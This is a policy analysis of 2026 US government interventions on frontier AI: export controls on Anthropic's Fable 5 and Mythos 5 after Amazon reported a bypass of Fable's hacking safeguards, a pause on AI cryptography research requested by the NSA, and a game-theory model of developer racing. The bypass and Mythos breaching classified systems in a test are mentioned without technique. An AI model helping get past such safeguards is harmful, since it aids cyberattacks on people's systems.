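On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary early access for officials. The same day, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in 15 countries for Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the new members included Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency.

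On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. Officials knew the release date in advance and did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

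Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another matter, and officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

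On Friday 12 June, senior officials met at the White House and then asked Anthropic to take the models down. In Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior official says the government spent hours begging the company to cooperate, while a person close to Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he did not agree to withdraw the models.

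At 5.21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for specified exports, and it takes effect without a public rule. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about ten that night it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

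### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Meanwhile, officials were becoming bolder with other developers. Axios reported on 25 June that they had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before releasing it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again before Fable. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could vet each Mythos partner but not the millions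 of people who might use Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the whole letter on 30 June, 18 days after sending it, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. After the dispute, the government was therefore likely to learn more about Anthropic's future models than it had about Fable.

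### Why lawyers called the letter novel

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He wrote in his letter that officials feared Anthropic's models would reach such services.

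BIS had already used is-informed letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But these letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The most novel step was treating the use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill giving BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

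Lutnick also applied export controls to the models themselves, whereas even the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a list of named countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off a bank in London or a hospital in Toronto.

The government's best response may be to point to distillation, training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese developer could copy much of Fable by asking it millions of questions, giving that developer access would be a little like giving it the weights. Harvard Law Review finds that existing rules suggest the opposite. Releasing a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export under those rules, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code.

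Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another argument, that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool that the rules already cover. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

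Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and notice steps in the 2018 act and which technical evaluations he had relied on. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments did not have to review such a letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

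No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. The company dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. BIS can therefore use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the committee that developers who bypass the voluntary scheme now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

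### Which information moved officials

Kessler denied that Amazon's warning had caused the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, and pointed to the government's own assessments of frontier models, which he said were CAISI's job. An administration official had given a different explanation in June, saying in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have got around the safeguards.

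The order of events supports the official's version.

| What officials learned | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking | From April | Held talks with Anthropic that fed into the June order |
| A company they linked to China had access to Mythos | Late May or early June | Asked Anthropic to cut it off |
| Fable's safeguards had done well in tests | Before 9 June | Raised no known objection to the release |
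| Amazon had got around some of those safeguards | 11 June | Demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models, then sent the letter |

Officials had known about the model's abilities for weeks and allowed its release, but they demanded its withdrawal a day after Jassy's call. Amazon's warning therefore very probably triggered the demand, even if government analysts checked the warning before Lutnick signed the letter.

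The warning might have had much less effect if officials had known nothing else. On the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The Next Web (2026) traces the remark to a Senate hearing. Tom's Hardware later reported that Rudd was describing an authorised exercise in which testers combined Mythos with other tools, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary hacker could do with it. But officials who had heard about the result still had good reason to worry about any gap in Fable's safeguards.

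Anthropic's disclosures had also alarmed officials. The company showed the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and the government approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, which denies this. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that SK Telecom had seven employees in China, though other companies in its parent group have large interests there. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access when the White House asked.

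Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the letter. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about Fable.

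Amazon's warning thus seems to have determined when the government acted, while earlier briefings, the partner list and the NSA's tests made officials ready to act. This complicates the argument that a developer's confidential reports lead to export controls, because Amazon was reporting on another company's model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its commercial interests conflicted. Anthropic had also said publicly in April that Mythos was dangerous, so officials would have been worried about it even without private briefings.

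Officials may also have overestimated what Amazon had found. They told Politico that they had consulted the NSA and felt they had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this. It later found that eight less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted.

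Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but other people can test the models it named, whereas the NSA's analysis is secret. If Anthropic is right, the government kept foreigners from using the model for 18 days over an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

A slower procedure might have caught such a mistake. Under the scheme O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, a coordinating office would receive a finding like Amazon's and pass it to technical agencies and the developer. Jassy instead took Amazon's finding to the Treasury secretary, and Anthropic had only a few hours to respond before the letter arrived.

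### Testing in Washington before London

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

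Anthropic had already withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute and released it only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September the company had twice declined to submit a model to the institute within a month.

The official said that existing policy was for American agencies to review every new frontier model first. Yet the British institute had helped test Fable before its June release. Both can be true if American agencies tested Fable before the British institute did, but in September Britain faced a wait that could last beyond a model's release.

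This request was short-lived too. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so American developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer approach to international work on AI safety.

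Much of what Britain learns about unreleased models comes from American companies. The September request showed that the United States could interrupt this flow of information, even to a close ally, without passing a law or publishing an order.

### Temporary defence or national advantage

On the night of the June letter, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That forecast supports the view that the controls were a temporary defence, because the official made it before the outcome was known and it proved roughly right. Foreign users then regained access to Fable at the same time as Americans, and the British institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. The government would have had little reason to allow this so soon if it had wanted to keep the models for itself.

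But 18 days is a short time to repair classified networks, and Lutnick did not say that anyone had done so. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and the government's work with Anthropic. The publicly visible changes were the new filter and Anthropic's promises to cooperate more closely. The letter may therefore have worked mainly as pressure on a company that had refused a request. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

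The government's motives are harder to judge because of its dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that this affected the export decision, and an official said that no other company's model had passed the level set by Mythos. Still, Jassy had warned about every developer's models, but Lutnick sent a letter only to Anthropic.

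The case for national advantage rests on who gets access first. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. When the licence requirement ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on readmitting its foreign Mythos partners. Mythos 5.1 also went to American organisations first. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early partners, although the White House calls participation voluntary. Even short restrictions can matter, because if Americans get every new model a month before anyone else, they always have a month's advantage.

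Allies bore much of the disruption from the June shutdown. South Korea's internet security agency had joined Glasswing only ten days earlier. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies and hospitals were trying out.

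The European Commission and Canada had published plans for more technological independence before Lutnick sent his letter, so the letter can't have caused them. But it gave the plans' supporters a strong new argument, much as Sputnik did for supporters of American missile programmes that were already under way.

The letter also undercut the administration's policy of selling American AI abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, says its willingness to cut off foreign users so suddenly shows that the export programme no longer matters to decision-makers. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, says any use of export controls encourages other suppliers to develop. If allies responded by training their own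 frontier models, more states would join the race. If they bought Chinese models instead, American controls would strengthen the main rival they were meant to hold back. Either change would take much longer than 18 days to become visible.

Either defence or a search for advantage could explain giving Americans access first, so outsiders would learn more from what officials do with the software flaws a model finds before foreigners get access. The June order created a clearinghouse for such flaws. If officials used it to warn foreign hospitals and banks while the model was still restricted to Americans, defence would be the better explanation. If the NSA kept the flaws secret so it could break into foreign networks, the delay would give the United States an advantage over its allies as well as its rivals.

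## Whether governments use confidential reports to slow racing among domestic developers

The June export controls held back one company while its competitors carried on. Officials who hear from every leading developer can instead ask them all to slow down together, so that none falls behind. In the autumn of 2026, the NSA tried this in one field, asking American companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

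### Why developers struggle to slow down together

Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test their next model, if the other waits too. Neither can see what the other is training, so neither can tell whether a promise to wait is sincere. If only one waits, it loses customers and perhaps staff to the other.

Officials who receive confidential reports from both companies know that both have models almost ready. They can make the same request of each on the same day and check later reports for signs of cheating. They can also apply pressure, because they award contracts and issue export licences.

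If the two companies made the agreement by themselves, it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. The agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that believing competition is unsafe doesn't justify suppressing it. Courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards that leave companies free to compete, so developers could probably agree on how to test a model more easily than on when to release it.

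Government involvement reduces companies' antitrust risk, but less than they might hope. If officials ask each company separately to slow down and each decides for itself to comply, the companies have made no agreement with each other. If they also coordinate among themselves, informal official approval may not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices gained no immunity from officials' tacit approval. The Justice Department can tell companies it doesn't intend to sue, but their customers can still sue.

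The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. Companies that join a formal voluntary agreement under the act can use that agreement as a defence against antitrust claims. But the attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and must publish that finding, which would be a problem if officials wanted to keep a pause secret.

### A model of racing and pacing

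In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses.

A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters strike, and it stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

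Each firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a yearly rate, r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold, and that the hazard above it is constant. If both pace forever, they face no danger and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the chance of surviving to earn them. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

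pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

Firms may still race. A firm that is slightly ahead, and expects its rival to race whatever happens, could slow down to the threshold until the rival catches up. It would avoid the hazard for a while but give up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It does better to keep racing unless λ is higher than that growth.

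These two cutoffs create three regions of risk. The table uses illustrative values of α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Race, because racing pays more than joint pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do |
| Above 0.30 | Pace, because racing no longer pays even against a rival that always races |

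A hazard of 0.10 gives roughly a 10% chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 0.30 gives about 26%. If r is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.20, pacing is worth 5 times current yearly profit and racing is worth 3.3 times. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A government can do the most good in this case, because it only has to convince each firm that the other will slow down.

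Below 0.10, a request alone would fail because either firm could profit by ignoring it, so officials would need to impose penalties. The public might strongly want them to, because the firms in the model consider only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.12, so firms can sustain pacing at a much lower level of danger. A government could therefore encourage pacing by funding safety research as well as by brokering agreements between firms.

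The model also shows why restraint is easier between domestic firms than between states. Before joint pacing can begin, the leading firm has to wait while the other races to catch up. Officials in Washington might not mind if OpenAI waited for Google, but they would mind if both waited for a Chinese developer. Fudenberg and Koh treat the players as firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The model also doesn't include a foreign company that stays outside the arrangement. If such a company kept racing, it would eventually catch up, and the domestic firms would then have to choose between losing their lead and abandoning their restraint.

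### What officials would need to pass on

So far, each firm can see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which only its developer knows what it can do. A firm that cheats can race for the whole delay before its rival notices. By then the rival can't catch up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

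With the same illustrative values and a hazard of 0.12, pacing is worth 5 times current yearly profit. Cheating is worth 4.77 times that profit if the delay is three months and 5.22 times if it is nine months, so pacing breaks down once the delay passes about six months. If the hazard is 0.20, pacing holds for delays of up to almost three years. Hidden progress matters only when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.30, because pacing fails below that range and holds above it regardless of the delay.

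Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay before rivals discover hidden progress by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, track their internal research. A government that receives confidential reports could also do this, but only if it shares some of what it learns with the companies. In the model, a firm resists cheating because its rival will find out and race. If officials learn about hidden progress and keep it to themselves, the rival still finds out only at release, so cheating stays as tempting as before unless officials punish it.

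Each company needs to know whether the other is keeping to the agreed speed, and officials could tell them without disclosing training methods or test scores. Officials would have to do this quickly, which is harder under the American framework because it reportedly encourages companies to submit models close to release.

Governments would have difficulty convincing companies that their rivals are not racing. Suppose officials discover that one company has been racing secretly for two months. Telling its rival may start the race they wanted to prevent, so they have a reason to keep quiet. If the companies expect this, they will ignore every assurance that no one is racing, and each will again have an incentive to race secretly. An independent auditor with a duty to inform both companies might be more credible than an official whose job is to prevent a race.

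Reports could also change what companies believe about danger, though the firms in the model already know the hazard exactly. One company may dismiss an alarming result as a quirk of its own AI system. If officials hear of similar results from two companies, they can tell both companies that the danger is real, which could make them willing to pace development instead of racing.

### The call to pace the frontier

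In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers appealed for pacing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

This suggests that the companies may be in the middle region, where each would slow down if the others did. But public support commits a company to little. A company that planned to race might also express it, because it would gain if its competitors slowed down.

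Critics have another explanation for government intervention, which is that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite this warning from the technology writer Cory Doctorow and from Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Horowitz has an interest in the outcome too, because his firm invests in start-ups that such protection might hurt.

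In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies gain from pacing only because it prevents disaster. With the values used above and no hazard, racing would be worth 10 times current yearly profit, twice as much as pacing. But in the model, development is free and no new company can enter. Real developers spend billions of dollars on each generation of models, so an agreed slowdown would save them money even if there were no danger. It could also give them time to lock in customers before a new competitor entered.

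The critics' charge is therefore plausible, but it applies more to some restraints than to others. Large companies can meet requirements for expensive audits or security clearances more easily than small ones can. But if officials ask three leading companies to stop one dangerous line of research, a start-up working on something else loses nothing.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about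 GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied.

Anthropic had shut off its two newest models 12 days earlier because of the export controls, and OpenAI, its main competitor, could have used an unrestricted launch to win over the customers Anthropic had lost. By delaying OpenAI as well, the government left OpenAI less to gain from Anthropic's setback. Officials don't seem to have intended this, and Altman described a request to OpenAI, not an arrangement covering Google and others. But the case shows that a government can keep one developer from profiting when another has to wait.

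The request slowed the model's release, but OpenAI could keep developing the next one. Delays of this kind may even make pacing harder. If a company normally keeps a model internal for four months and a government review adds three, its competitors have to wait seven months to see what it has built. With a hazard of 0.12, that would be long enough to make cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless officials gave the competitors some information in the meantime.

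### The cryptography pause

According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

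This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. So the request may have been meant more to control who did the work than to stop it completely.

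Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Faisal, relaying a New York Times report of 3 December, writes that the request came "in recent weeks". Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. News of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November.

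VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, but Geo News's sources say that all three did. Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to a joint statement that doesn't mention a pause. If the companies were also unsure whether the others had paused, each had some reason to fear that a competitor was still working. The NSA could have reassured them, but there is no public evidence about what it told each company.

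Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own efforts to break encryption. A pause reduces that danger because it leaves fewer results to steal. But the companies already had some results, and VandeHei notes that they are responsible for their own security. The safest course was to get people to replace the vulnerable encryption before anyone could attack it, which would make the results less useful.

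### The public warning

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics from the systems in which the AI companies had found weaknesses. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three AI developers, backed the call that night.

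Some of this work was already under way. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's existing schedule had a deadline on 1 January. But VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a series of messages that confused the public. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later, the NSA told people to move faster towards post-quantum encryption. The same day, it joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

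OpenAI and Anthropic tried to clear this up in their joint statement of 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

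In the statement, the companies argued mildly against long pauses. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also described their tests as a way to find weaknesses early and give defenders time. They didn't criticise the NSA directly.

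### Turning a request into rules

By then the NSA was considering more permanent rules, and the sources in Geo News said it had shared a proposal with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would be the first to see any significant code-breaking results. The companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. If compulsory, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the government tried to control encryption exports in the 1990s.

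On a podcast, Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. His wording suggests he wouldn't necessarily accept the same control over other research.

Others doubted that the rules would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, said foreign AI companies would simply do the research that American ones could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead. If the lead is six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, the share is at most about a third. The lead in this branch of mathematics may also differ from the general lead in AI.

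The pause also harms defence, because researchers who could be finding other weaknesses for people to fix are at a standstill. The other source said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. A clearance requirement would also favour companies with mostly American research staff and experience of secret government work, so it could protect some incumbents even if nobody intended it to.

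### Rejected models and the White House Accord

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't explain why officials objected to the models or name them, so some may be cases that are already public, such as Anthropic's in June.

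If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which does not authorize officials to demand permits, so any rejection would have to rely on persuasion or some other power. The headline of an August article by Tucker mentioned work on "secret safety measures", and its summary said lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

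Keeping the rejections secret also makes them much less effective at easing competition. A company that has to hold back a model may not know that officials have blocked its competitor's model too. It could conclude that only it is losing time and rush its next project to make up for the delay.

More is public about who is taking part in the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that all six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

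These deadlines don't limit how fast the companies can develop AI. They might still help with pacing later, because auditors who examined unreleased models could tell each company whether the others were keeping to an agreement. The auditors would have to look at internal progress as well as safety procedures, and the companies would have to let them share their findings. With a common deadline, no signatory has to pay for an auditor while its competitors go without one.

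### How much the companies slowed down

Officials probably slowed racing in cryptography among American developers. If Geo News's sources are right, three companies stopped much the same work within a few weeks of one another, and each might have hesitated to stop alone. The companies had their own reasons for caution, including the damage a leak could do to their reputations, so some might have paused without being asked. But researchers' frustration suggests that the request held back work that some of them wanted to do.

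There is much less evidence of a broader slowdown. OpenAI staggered one release, and officials may have held back several other models. Meanwhile, Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.1 by September. The unreleased models that Mills described also suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI kept advancing internally while public releases were delayed. The pause might even have sped up other projects if companies moved researchers and computing power to them from cryptography.

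The companies' internal schedules would be better evidence. If every company slowed its training runs or hired researchers more slowly after a government request, officials would have slowed the race as a whole. If the companies changed only their release dates, officials would have slowed only the part that the public can see.

### Restraint at home and advantage abroad

Officials justified cooperation between the companies and the government partly as a way to support American leadership abroad. On 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force that oversees the accord, called this cooperation "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Caputo and colleagues also quote him as saying that the administration wanted to ensure American leadership in these technologies, guided by the safety, security and prosperity of Americans.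 He treated safety and leadership as compatible and did not say which would take priority if they conflicted.

Fear of Chinese theft gave officials a reason to slow American companies even though they wanted the United States to stay ahead, because a discovery that China steals does not extend the American lead. On this reasoning, officials should be most willing to slow research that a rival could easily copy and use, and less willing to slow work that mainly benefits the country doing it, such as designing better chips.

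But the public warning is evidence that they weren't only seeking an advantage. The NSA breaks codes, so weaknesses that nobody else knew about would have been extremely useful to it. Telling everyone to change their encryption helped foreign governments and companies, as well as Americans, protect themselves. The NSA may have had little choice, because at least three companies knew about the weaknesses and were pressing the government to move quickly. It also presumably has stored intercepted messages that it could still try to read after their senders had switched encryption.

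The fate of the paused research will make the government's aims clearer. If the small teams that coordinate with the NSA use their time to check that the new standards are sound, the pause will have served mainly as defence. If they keep looking for ways to read other countries' messages while the rest of the industry waits, the pause will have stopped companies from competing with each other in code-breaking so that the state could compete more effectively with other countries.

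## How rival governments learn what was reported, and how they respond

A rival government can learn what a developer has reported by stealing the report from the government that received it, stealing the same information from the developer, or watching what officials do and inferring what they have heard. American officials wanted developers to pause code-breaking research partly because they feared that China would steal the results.

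A spy who copies a report learns what a model can do and that officials know it. A spy inside the developer may get the model's weights, which would give the rival government the capability itself. A government that only watches from outside gains no capability and has to guess how strong the model is.

### A second copy to steal

Reporting gives rivals a second place to steal sensitive information from. Suppose that in a given year a rival has a 30% chance of stealing it from the developer and an independent 10% chance of stealing it from the government. Reporting then raises the overall chance of theft from 30% to 37%. But officials who know what a company has built may help to protect it. If their help cut the developer's risk to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 23.5%. On these numbers, reporting makes the secret safer if that help cuts the developer's risk below about 22%.

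Developers could make their models much more secure. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a RAND scale with five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the world's best attackers. Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second level. The highest level would cost more than any one company is likely to pay, and isolating a company's networks could slow its research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies can't hold off a foreign state alone. It also warns that, without reporting, Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American leaders do.

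### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

Soviet leaders learned about the atomic bomb in all three ways. In the summer of 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee secretly told the government that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow had the main findings by autumn, probably from John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to the report. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

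The most useful material came from inside the Manhattan Project. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, told Soviet intelligence in late 1944 about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Klaus Fuchs gave a courier a much fuller description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the four-year American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. Some historians think it saved less, because a shortage of uranium delayed the project more than any gap in knowledge did. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, also suspected disinformation and had scientists check the stolen results.

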